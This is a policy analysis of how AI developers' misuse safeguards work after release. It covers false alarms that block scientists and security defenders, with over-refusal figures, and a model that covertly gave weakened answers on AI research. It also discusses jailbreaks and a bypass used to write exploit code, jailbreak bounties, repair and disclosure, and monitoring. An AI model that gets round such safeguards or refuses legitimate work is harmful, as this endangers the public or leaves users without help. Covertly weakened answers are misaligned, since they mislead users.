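The absence of a known catastrophe is weaker evidence still. If successful attacks happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is:

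P(no attacks) = e^(−λt)

In the invented example of 20 attackers a year, the expected number of successful attacks was 0.23 a year with the guarded model and 0.70 with the unguarded one. The chance of a year with no successful attack is about 79% if the safeguards work and 50% if they do nothing. Someone who began with even odds on whether the safeguards worked should be only about 62% confident that they do after one year without a successful attack, and would need more than six such years to reach 95%.

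Developers replace their models every few months, so they will never have six years of evidence about one product. They can much more quickly collect records of misuse attempts that safeguards interrupted or missed. These records would be more useful if developers also published ordinary cases and explained how they had searched for them.

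## What do strict safeguards cost scientists and defenders?

Reports of misuse describe the attackers whom safeguards caught, but not the customers who set off the same filters while asking about a blood test or a faulty server. Because misuse is rare, these customers almost certainly far outnumber the attackers.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Suppose that one request in a million is malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones. Out of 100 million requests, 100 are malicious, and the classifier catches 99 of them. It also blocks about a million legitimate requests, or about 10,000 for each malicious one it catches.

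The share of blocked requests that are malicious is:

P = b · s / (b · s + (1 − b) · f)

Here b is the share of all requests that are malicious, s is the share of malicious requests that the classifier catches, and f is the share of legitimate requests that it blocks. In the example, P is about 0.01%. The table shows how other invented classifiers would do on the same 100 million requests.

| Classifier | Malicious requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked per malicious one caught |
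|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 1% | 1 | 1,000,000 | 10,100 |
| Catches 100%, wrongly blocks 1% | 0 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 0.15% | 1 | 150,000 | 1,500 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.15% | 5 | 150,000 | 1,600 |

Malicious requests are so rare that catching all of them hardly changes the ratio, but cutting the false-alarm rate by 85% reduces it almost sevenfold.

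The same classifier blocks fewer legitimate requests for each malicious one where misuse is more common. If one request in 1,000 were malicious, it would block about ten legitimate requests for each malicious one. A developer can therefore spare most customers from false alarms by filtering only the subjects where attackers' requests are concentrated. But the specialists who work on those subjects then get nearly all the false alarms.

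Blocking even 10,000 legitimate requests to catch one malicious request can be worthwhile. Suppose each false alarm costs the user an average of $1 in lost time, so catching one malicious request costs about $10,000. If the classifier is meant to prevent a $10 billion catastrophe, it breaks even when one in a million malicious requests would have led to that catastrophe. Nobody knows whether the true rate is higher or lower. The time lost also varies widely between users. A student may lose a minute, while an epidemiologist in the middle of an outbreak may lose a day.

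Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said the company tolerates "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution", according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*.

### Fable 5's biology filter

Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic reported that any safeguard stepped in during under 5% of sessions on average. The average can be this low because most customers don't ask about biology. If biologists account for 3% of sessions and the filter stops every one of them, the average is only 3%, but biologists can't use the product for their work at all.

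Small error rates also add up over a long session. If a filter wrongly blocks one request in 400, a session of 20 requests has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. A false alarm is a nuisance in a conversation, but it can ruin a task that takes the model many steps. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* reports that harmless requests set off Fable 5's safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

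On 7 August, Anthropic loosened the biology filter. Its staff had rewritten the rules the classifier learns from to describe harmless uses in more detail, and had asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to a weaker model. Customers could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and biology coursework, and clinicians could use it for more of their work.

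Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Its reason was that much legitimate research resembles weapons work. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from toxic parts of snake venom.

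#### Who got the 85% reduction?

In August, Anthropic applied the 85% figure to biology fallbacks across its products, but in September its *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the August description is right and the filter still blocked all the professional work it had blocked before, such work caused at most about 15% of the original fallbacks, and most of the blocked questions were everyday ones. The September description doesn't support this estimate. Under either description, virologists gained little or nothing from the change.

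The virologist's blocked requests may not count as false positives. Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on content outside the range it wants to restrict, and that range includes dual-use research. When the classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus, it is working as intended, and Anthropic's false-positive rate does not rise. A developer could reduce that rate to zero and still block every professional virologist. To measure how much safeguards hinder science, the developer would have to count all refusals of legitimate work, including those its policy requires.

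#### The missing miss rate

Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. It gave no miss rate in the August announcement or in the one for Fable 5.1. The figures it published in 2025 for earlier biology classifiers don't show the new classifier's miss rate, because Anthropic has since retrained the classifier under different rules.

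Both classifiers in the last two rows of the table cut false alarms by 85%, and a customer could not tell them apart, but one misses one malicious request in 100 and the other misses five. A developer can reduce false alarms by making a classifier better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones, or by making it less strict. Anthropic says it did the first. That is plausible, since everyday medical questions are fairly easy to separate from weapons research, but outsiders would need the miss rate before and after the change to confirm it.

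### An outbreak and a break-in

Digital Trends, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. It does not report how long the restrictions delayed them or whether they switched to another model.

Stobbe (2026), in *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say*, describes a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in early May 2026, a month before Fable 5 came out. If this was the outbreak in question, as seems likely, the researchers were using an earlier Claude model, and Fable 5's near-total block on biology did not cause the problem. Even an older filter, which Anthropic had aimed at weapons rather than at biology in general, would have been enough to hinder their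 work.

Defenders in cybersecurity have the same problem, because they often have to do what an attacker does. CBS News reports that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models after the break-in by OpenAI's agents because Claude Opus and Claude Fable had blocked its reverse engineering (taking software apart to learn how it works). The safeguards did not stop the investigation, but they kept the victim of an attack from using some of the best tools.

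The dispute over Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 concerned another skill that attackers and defenders both need. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said these centred on a jailbreak that let the model write proofs of concept, short programs that show how to exploit a flaw. Security teams often use these programs to understand a flaw and to check that a repair works. They also have less time for this than they used to. Axios reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos wrote an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows in 31 minutes. A defender whose model refuses the same task has to write the program by hand or trust the patch without testing it this way.

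In September, Anthropic began letting the public Fable 5.1 search for software flaws. It said the cyber safeguards would interrupt users of Claude Code, its programming tool, about 60% less often per session. Part of that reduction came from allowing searches for flaws, so the figure overstates how much better the classifier became at telling attackers from defenders. Requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and scanning compiled programs for flaws still go to weaker models.

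### What tests show about refusals

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models with 500 requests about weapons, political violence and crime, which experts had written to get past safeguards. For each one, the experts also wrote a harmless request on a similar topic. For example, they paired a request for nerve agent laboratory protocols with one for aspirin protocols. A model gets a risk score for how much its answers to the dangerous requests could help, and an over-refusal score for turning down the harmless ones. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

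| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| OpenAI o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.1 | 0.06 |

Among these four models, those that gave less dangerous help also refused more harmless requests, but the size of the tradeoff varied a great deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 8 points lower than o1 on risk, but its over-refusal score was about four times as high. This suggests that a developer can sometimes spare users many refusals by giving up a little protection, or improve both with better training.

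The models are now old, and the test provides little evidence about specialists. Only 30 of the 500 dangerous requests concern biology. Knight and colleagues left out hacking, partly because they could not separate its harmful uses from its legitimate ones. A request for an aspirin protocol is also much easier to recognise as harmless than a vaccine researcher's question about a live virus, so a low over-refusal score does not show that professionals can use the model.

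Anthropic's own products allow a more recent comparison, because a Fable model and the matching Mythos model differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests programming rather than hacking, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The safeguards therefore seem to have lowered Fable's score by about five points. The gap was much smaller on a set of scientific computing tasks, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. But that may only mean that few of the tasks touched a restricted subject.

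Fallback makes it harder to estimate how much safeguards hinder scientists, because a blocked scientist still gets an answer from a weaker model. In a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Claude Opus 5.5, without safeguards, scored 82.6%. If a blocked request reached Opus 5.5 and that model's own filters let it through, the scientist would lose very little, and so would an attacker with a similar request. It is therefore hard for fallback to seriously obstruct attackers on a task without also obstructing scientists.

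#### Knowing which model answered

Scientists also need to know when a safeguard has changed an answer. Fable 5's fallbacks were visible to users, but at launch the model also gave deliberately weakened answers, with no notice to the user, when it detected research into building advanced AI models. Anthropic estimated that this restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman reports that after AI researchers accused the company of secret sabotage, it apologised within about a day and said it would make the restriction visible.

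Hiding a restriction spares the developer complaints, but it also prevents users from noticing or reporting false alarms. A researcher might conclude that a method doesn't work when the restriction had only weakened the model's answer. The problem is milder when the system visibly falls back to another model, but a single analysis may then mix output from both. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* advises laboratories to record the exact model, the time and every fallback, and to repeat important analyses.

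### Who gets the less restricted models?

Developers' main remedy for false alarms is vetted access. The developer investigates an organisation once and can then let thousands of its requests through without having to guess the purpose of each one.

Anthropic first did this on a large scale in cybersecurity, with Project Glasswing, which it has since extended to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. Security teams can now apply to a broader Cyber Verification Program, which covers Mythos 5.2 and versions with fewer cyber restrictions of the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic still keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days by default.

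With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a similar programme for biology, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. It gives life sciences professionals a Mythos model whose biology filter allows research and development, while all other safeguards stay on. The 30-day storage rule also applies. Anthropic had enrolled its first participants by the start of September and promised to admit more scientists.

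OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges the need for such a route, conceding that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The programme is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI, which reviews their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI also offers GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life sciences research. Organisations with business contracts and academic laboratories at US universities can apply for it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Approval covers named users, and buying a subscription is not enough. eWeek's *GPT-Rosalind* adds that customers must meet governance, security and oversight requirements, and names Amgen, Moderna and Novo Nordisk among the organisations in the rollout.

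OpenAI also has a lower tier, which lets vetted organisations use its ordinary models for biology after describing themselves and their planned uses (OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*). Anyone can install a free plugin that connects OpenAI's Codex tool to more than 50 scientific tools and databases (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind*), but the plugin does not include the specialised model.

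In cybersecurity, OpenAI's equivalent for GPT-6 Astra is Daybreak Blue, which is for vetted defenders. It allows most requests for proof-of-concept attacks, so someone who gets hold of a Daybreak Blue account has little need for a jailbreak.

### Laboratories that do not qualify

Large companies can meet these conditions more easily than a laboratory with three staff because they already have contracts, security teams and biosafety officers. Price is a separate obstacle. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers a special plan to heads of academic and nonprofit laboratories and up to $50,000 in credits per project, but researchers in biology and chemistry still face limits on what they can ask.

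The risk of accidents is an argument for denying some small laboratories access. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* warns that AI may bring more hobbyists, newcomers and under-resourced laboratories into work with dangerous materials without adequate protection against accidents. Even a well-meaning team can do great harm if it lets a pathogen escape. But this is a reason to assess a laboratory's biosafety, which a small team can demonstrate, rather than its size or its contract with the developer. A laboratory that is refused access may also turn to an open-weight model, and the developer then loses the chance to require better precautions.

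Small security teams seem to have an easier route. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes enrolling in OpenAI's cyber programme and then applying to Anthropic's as a developer who writes a blog. One applicant's experience does not show how many applicants are accepted, and neither company's announcements include the number of applications it rejects.

Nationality has been a harder barrier. After the export controls of June 2026, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. In September it limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations as well, while it worked with the government on wider access. In the cruise ship outbreak, for example, epidemiologists boarded the ship in Praia, Cape Verde, and its next stop was Tenerife, Spain. A health agency in either place could not have joined a programme restricted to US organisations.

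Some governments can negotiate their own access. The UK is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, according to a government text in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised the lab up to £100 million, largely in credits for using their models, along with trusted access. Countries without that bargaining power must wait for the general programmes to open.

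Developers may also face a conflict of interest when they choose who gets access. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that Anthropic has its own biology laboratory, intends to run drug programmes, and bought the biotechnology startup Coefficient Bio for about $400 million. A spokesperson said that the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Anthropic now decides which outside scientists may use its best biology model while doing biology itself. Nothing suggests that it has refused a competitor for commercial reasons, but published criteria and a right of appeal would make its decisions easier to trust.

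### Stolen accounts and insiders

Exempt accounts are worth stealing, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one will be stolen or resold. If each account has a 0.1% chance of this in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one case among 50 accounts is about 5%. Anthropic agreed to let a single life sciences company use 10,000 exemptions. With that many accounts, the chance is over 99.99%, and the developer should expect about ten cases a year. A programme wide enough to include small and foreign laboratories therefore can't rely on vetting alone.

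Attackers already obtain access through resale and theft. The platform behind the chikungunya grant application resold ordinary Claude access to scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, and a political hacker ran a campaign on stolen keys. Nobody has publicly reported a similar breach of the biology programmes, but they are new and have few members. Developers can reduce the danger by tying an exemption to particular staff and devices, and by unlocking only the subjects that a project needs. An influenza vaccine team, for example, doesn't need unrestricted answers about toxins, and keeping those locked would limit what a thief could gain from its login.

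Insiders are harder to stop because they pass the checks honestly. When Anthropic exempted users from its classifiers in 2025, its staff examined an organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security (Anthropic). They could not tell from these checks what an individual employee intended. A single missing answer could also help a skilled scientist in a well-equipped laboratory most. But unlike anonymous customers, such people are few, their employers know them, and their colleagues may notice unusual work.

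Monitoring has to cover what vetting misses, but many companies don't want an AI developer to keep their research data. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system therefore stores prompts and answers on the customer's own cloud infrastructure and checks them automatically for misuse. By default, the customer's staff carry out any human review. This offers reasonable protection against a rogue employee if the reviewers are independent of that person, but weak protection if the reviewer is the culprit or the whole organisation is a front.

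Until that system is ready, some members of the Cyber Verification Program whose existing agreements bar Anthropic from storing their data can keep those agreements for Mythos 5.2. A few customers may therefore use Anthropic's strongest hacking model without leaving any records for the company to examine later. Even the standard 30 days of records could be too short in biology, where a dangerous project may take many months and each month's questions may look harmless on their own.

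### Does the benefit survive the filter?

A developer that accounts for safeguards when estimating a release's risk also has to account for them when estimating its benefit. Suppose a model without filters would give the public 100 units of benefit a year, 70 from programming and office work and 30 from biology. A filter that blocks all biology requests reduces the benefit to 70. Sending those requests to a weaker model adds nothing, because biologists could already use that model. If the expected harm with safeguards in place is 80 units a year, the release does more harm than good, but a developer that still counted the full 100 units of benefit would approve it.

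Anthropic's promotion of Fable 5 encouraged this mistake. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that the company presented the model as a leading tool for drug discovery, while its safeguards sent biological and chemical questions to an older model. The public release therefore had to be justified by benefits other than new medicines, such as those from programming, office work and the sciences that the filter does not cover. In planetary science, for example, Fable 5.1 used old radar images to produce a more detailed elevation map of a third of Venus.

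The results in biology came from Mythos 5.1, the version that the public cannot use. It designed proteins to bind to 12 targets, and outside laboratories confirmed that nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15%. These are Anthropic's own figures, and binding to a target is only the first step towards a drug. But they give some idea of what researchers outside the vetted programmes are missing.

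Anthropic's defence is that the realistic alternative was no public release for weeks or months. Biologists blocked from using Fable 5 for their work still had the models they had used before, and everyone else gained a better one. This is a good argument for a temporary block, but it weakens the longer the block lasts, because laboratories with access can pull ahead of those without it. The block on everyday medical questions lasted about two months. The first professional researchers were vetted and given access after nearly three months, and many others are still waiting.

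Outsiders also have difficulty judging whether the remaining restrictions do more good than harm. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic has disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although outside groups did examine other dangers. Scientists who can't use the model have to rely on the company's own claim that answering their questions would be dangerous.

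Scientists and defenders who lack access to a model can still get some of its benefits. Mythos 5.1 rewrote seven open-source programs that biologists use to analyse genes and proteins, making them up to 2.5 times as fast with identical results. Anthropic plans to publish the improved versions for any laboratory to run. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a similar approach, in which the company sponsors trusted developers who build tools for early detection and outbreak modelling. A health agency could use such a tool without qualifying for the model behind it, as long as the tool does what the agency needs. Such a tool would not have helped a CDC researcher with an unexpected question about a particular virus.

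## How are safeguards kept working after release?

A developer relies on tests done before launch to decide that its safeguards are good enough. The product then stays on sale for months, while attackers and the product itself change.

A model faces far more attackers after release. If 10,000 customers each spend six minutes a week trying to get past Claude Fable 5's filters, that is 1,000 hours every week, roughly what outside testers spent in total before its release. Most of these customers are less skilled than the testers, but a jailbreak that one of them finds can spread to the others and keep working for months. Futurism reports that researchers at Ben-Gurion University tried a jailbreak technique that was more than seven months old, and it still worked on many leading models.

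After release, a product may gain new tools, or other companies may start to sell it. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic therefore promised to reconsider its case that the safeguards are adequate before using a model in a new kind of product or offering a new form of access, such as letting customers train the model further. A new version can also be worse in some respects. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the model underlying Fable 5.1, cooperates with misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 and more readily accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify.

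Commercial pressure mostly favours looser filters, because customers notice blocked requests but can't see the attacks a filter misses. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggests that a more intelligent model may no longer be enough for a successful release, and that developers must also address customers' concerns. Loosening a filter can be the right decision, as it was for the everyday medical questions that Fable 5 used to block. But the launch tests covered the old filter, so they are weaker evidence about the new one.

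### From a report to a repair

Before a developer can fix a jailbreak, it has to learn that the jailbreak exists. In 2025 Anthropic offered $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks of its biological and chemical weapons filters, with higher rewards for those that worked more widely and gave better answers. It calculated that a skilled tester who succeeded after 50 hours could earn $520 an hour, but if only one such search in ten succeeds, the average is $52 an hour. A criminal could also sell the same jailbreak several times, and ten buyers at $5,000 each would pay almost twice the top reward. Anthropic committed to comparing its rewards with black-market prices and counting its active testers. The count matters because a lack of reports is less reassuring if fewer people are looking.

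Staff then triage reports by urgency. During the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It plans to use its draft severity scale to decide how to respond. In the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

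According to Anthropic's 2025 report, staff respond to a reported jailbreak by using a language model to write many variations of it, then retraining the classifier on them. This takes 30 to 40 minutes. Testing the result takes another one or two hours, and deploying it can take days. Anthropic expected to complete many such repairs within one to ten days. An attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may require a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months.

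Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from a previous red-teaming exercise, split into an earlier and a later half. After staff retrained the classifier on variations of the earlier attacks, the success rate of the later ones fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is good evidence that a repair can stop more than the exact jailbreak reported. But both halves came from the same exercise, so someone with a very different approach might succeed more often. Anthropic expects that some attacks will get around such repairs entirely.

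The faster a developer fixes jailbreaks, the more of them a safety case can tolerate. Anthropic's forecast is that a jailbreak will be available on one day in every five to ten. The table shows how many jailbreaks a year would fit that forecast if no two are available at the same time.

| Days that each jailbreak works | Jailbreaks a year, at one day in ten | Jailbreaks a year, at one day in five |
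|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.5 | 73 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

A single jailbreak that takes two months to fix could therefore use up the whole year's allowance. The count has to start when the jailbreak becomes public, so retraining a classifier in 40 minutes achieves little if the developer takes three weeks to notice the problem. The quick fixes would meet Clymer and colleagues' one-month limit, but some of the slow ones would exceed it.

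### Checking that the repair worked

Repairing a safeguard can make it block more harmless requests. In Anthropic's 2025 test, the retrained classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of harmless biology questions, up from 17.9% before retraining. Anthropic thought it could correct this by training on more harmless examples. The classifier it added to Fable 5 in June 2026 also caused more false alarms. Loosening a filter to reduce false alarms may let the original attack through again.

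Developers should run the same checks after loosening a filter as after tightening it. The checks should cover every product that uses the filter and include the reported jailbreak, variations of it, a stored collection of older jailbreaks and a large set of harmless requests. Outside testers should take part, since AISI kept finding new jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 after OpenAI fixed the earlier ones. Anthropic credits AISI and CAISI with materially improving the security of its systems.

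Developers also need to report results in the same terms each time. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'* reports that two outside organisations tested Fable 5.1's safeguards and the security company Gray Swan ran automated tests. It also reports that Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak". This is a weaker claim than finding no universal jailbreak, because a universal jailbreak known only to a trusted researcher scores zero for discoverability on Anthropic's draft scale and so could fall below the critical level.

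The simplest check is whether the filter is running. In 2025 Anthropic said that an output classifier failure that led the model to answer harmful requests would be somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was available, and that it expected such failures to be rare. However, its biological weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' chats for about eleven months.

While staff work on a repair, the developer can ban the attackers it has identified, though the operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days of a ban. If the repair fails, the developer may have to block a whole subject or take the model offline. Anthropic's 2025 report is vaguest about this last step. It lists extra filters, more thorough classifiers and larger rewards as possible responses, but these are examples rather than commitments, and taking a model offline is not among them. Anthropic does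 promise to consider costly measures if jailbreaks prove much more common than it forecast. It suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 in response to a government order.

### Who should be told about a jailbreak?

Someone who finds a jailbreak may have nowhere safe to report it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report one. Both companies run reward programmes for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which researchers must apply to join. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. A member may therefore be unable to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

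Anthropic's channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement. They can also tell other affected developers, and can publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

Other developers direct people to less suitable channels. Google offers feedback buttons in its products, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that the buttons gave users no way to describe a jailbreak method. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, provides an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak and included evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

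Researchers also take a personal risk, because trying to get harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies. Companies often have safe-harbour rules, which protect people who test security in good faith, but these may not cover jailbreaks.

#### Proposals for reform

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to accept reports year-round and publish the criteria it uses to grade them. They also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. Under their proposal, non-disclosure agreements would let researchers inform governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed.

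In the longer term, the two propose an independent clearinghouse to receive and grade jailbreak reports. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and keep each report confidential for a set period while developers fix the problem. Researchers could then publish their work and collect a reward funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how many reports it had received and how long each developer took to fix the jailbreaks. CERT/CC, a coordination centre, has handled reports of software flaws in this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC.

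The think tank CNAS (2026) would give the US government a larger role. It recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency meet model developers every month. It also recommends that the government collect reports of new jailbreaks centrally, assess their severity and choose a proportionate response. Officials had no such process when Amazon's chief executive told them about the Fable 5 bypass.

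#### Objections to wider disclosure

Google argues that reporting programmes are the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's retraining experiment supports this, though Anthropic's longer repairs show that some fixes do take a long time. But developers still need to receive reports of jailbreaks that are slow to fix, and those reports should stay confidential for longer.

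Publishing a jailbreak is also riskier than publishing most software flaws. A software patch protects everyone who installs it, but a jailbreak that one developer has fixed may still work on other developers' models, including open-weight ones that nobody can recall. Barton-Cooper and Gleave partly accept this point and would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. A clearinghouse would have to protect its records just as carefully, because a collection of working jailbreaks would be very valuable to a thief.

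Developers may also fear that a record of known dangers could help someone sue them. This may explain why some prefer not to acknowledge reports, but it's a poor reason to leave the public exposed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in this, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers, but their main proposals are still reasonable. The developer needs the full details of a jailbreak immediately, and other developers with the same weakness need them soon afterwards. The public mostly needs to know how serious the jailbreak was and how long it worked. Publishing that information would let outsiders check forecasts such as Anthropic's one day in five to ten.

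### Monitoring against customers' privacy

Many banks, law firms and other businesses with confidential data want zero data retention, where the developer discards each request after checking it. Anthropic ended this option for its most capable models when it began storing Fable 5's traffic for 30 days to find attacks spread over many requests. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, nobody at the company can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a log records each time they do.

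Anthropic expected customers to object to its data retention requirement. It predicted in a company report, quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. In August OpenAI announced a way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and answers, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

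Anthropic changed its policy on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the system that lets customers store the records themselves, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). It wrote there that checking each interaction separately and then discarding the data is "not sufficient". But it gave eligible customers zero data retention until the new system was ready, and the public beta did not open until 23 November, almost twelve weeks later.

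For those customers, Anthropic had suspended a safeguard that it considered necessary. The risk was probably modest, because the filters still checked individual requests and a large bank is unlikely to plan an attack. However, Anthropic had kept data partly because thieves use stolen business accounts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that a thief's requests can look ordinary when software examines them one at a time. Anthropic should therefore have treated its safeguards as less effective for these accounts during the suspension.

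#### How the new system works

The new system still requires 30 days of records, and its software alerts the customer when it finds signs of misuse. Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that an alert lists the type of harm and identifies the suspicious conversations. Anthropic receives the alert but cannot open the conversations. The customer's security team reads them and reports back to Anthropic. On Amazon Bedrock and some Google services, the cloud company operates the safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

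The system restores the ability to spot patterns across many requests, but Anthropic now depends on its customers to investigate them. A customer with too few security staff may leave alerts unread. Anthropic also can't use the stored data to train its classifiers. If an attacker uses a new jailbreak through a customer's account, Anthropic may therefore not learn enough to block it unless the customer passes on the details. Contracts could require customers to share those details within a fixed time.

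The 30-day limit also helps patient attackers, since someone who sends 60 related requests evenly over six months leaves only about ten in any 30-day period. Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic had not disclosed how long a period its software examines at once.

Metz reports that OpenAI is testing a method that would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its model processes them. If it adopts this method, OpenAI would have to rely on automated checks or on customers to investigate misuse, and it would need to show that these work before counting them as safeguards.

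### Older models

Developers often keep selling older models because customers have built products around them. For example, Anthropic offers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 at the same time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that attackers will probably try several models, so overall security depends greatly on the least protected capable models they can reach. The avian influenza researcher whom Anthropic investigated had used two of its less capable models, which had lighter safeguards.

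An older model's safeguards may become less effective as attackers develop new techniques. Failure First's *What does a four-year-old DAN prompt tell us about AI safety regulation* describes a small test of eight models against 64 attack scenarios from a four-year period. The models generally resisted older techniques better than newer ones. If a developer stops updating a model, it will probably face more and more attacks that its safeguards were never trained to resist.

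The model's biological knowledge stays dangerous, unlike its knowledge of software flaws that companies have since repaired. The old model may add less risk once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, but this doesn't make its answers safer.

A developer can patch an older model, restrict it or retire it.

| Option | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Put the newest classifiers in front of the old model | More computing and possibly more false alarms |
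| Restrict | Block dangerous subjects, or admit only vetted users | Honest users lose access, and attackers can steal accounts |
| Retire | Stop offering the model | Customers have to rebuild their products, and the weights still need protection |

Patching is usually the best first choice because a classifier is separate from the model, so the developer can reuse it. The developer still has to test the new combination of classifier and model, and should retire a model that is too old to be worth this effort.

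In 2025 Anthropic promised to keep an inventory of its deployed models and assess whether it could still provide filters, access controls, monitoring and rapid repairs for them. The commitment is useful, but it sets no age or condition for retiring a model. Newer protections also do not automatically extend to other models. For example, the 30-day storage rule applies to Mythos-class models and future ones of similar ability, but Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that Anthropic did not impose it on the latest Opus. A stronger promise would give every model above a capability threshold the current filters for as long as it is on sale.

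### When should a safeguard lose its credit?

A developer should decide before launch under what conditions it will stop relying on a safeguard, because it will be under pressure to keep selling the product when something goes wrong. Developers' published figures and past failures suggest several such conditions.

| Event | Credit to withdraw | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|
| A public universal jailbreak for biological weapons still works after ten days | Credit for the biology filters | Block the whole subject for ordinary users |
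| A jailbreak produces a working attack on unpatched critical software that other tools cannot produce | Credit for the cyber filters | Restrict cyber work to vetted users and warn the software's maker |
| Highly effective public jailbreaks are available on more than 18 days in a 90-day period | Credit based on the forecast of one day in five | Recalculate the risk with the observed figure |
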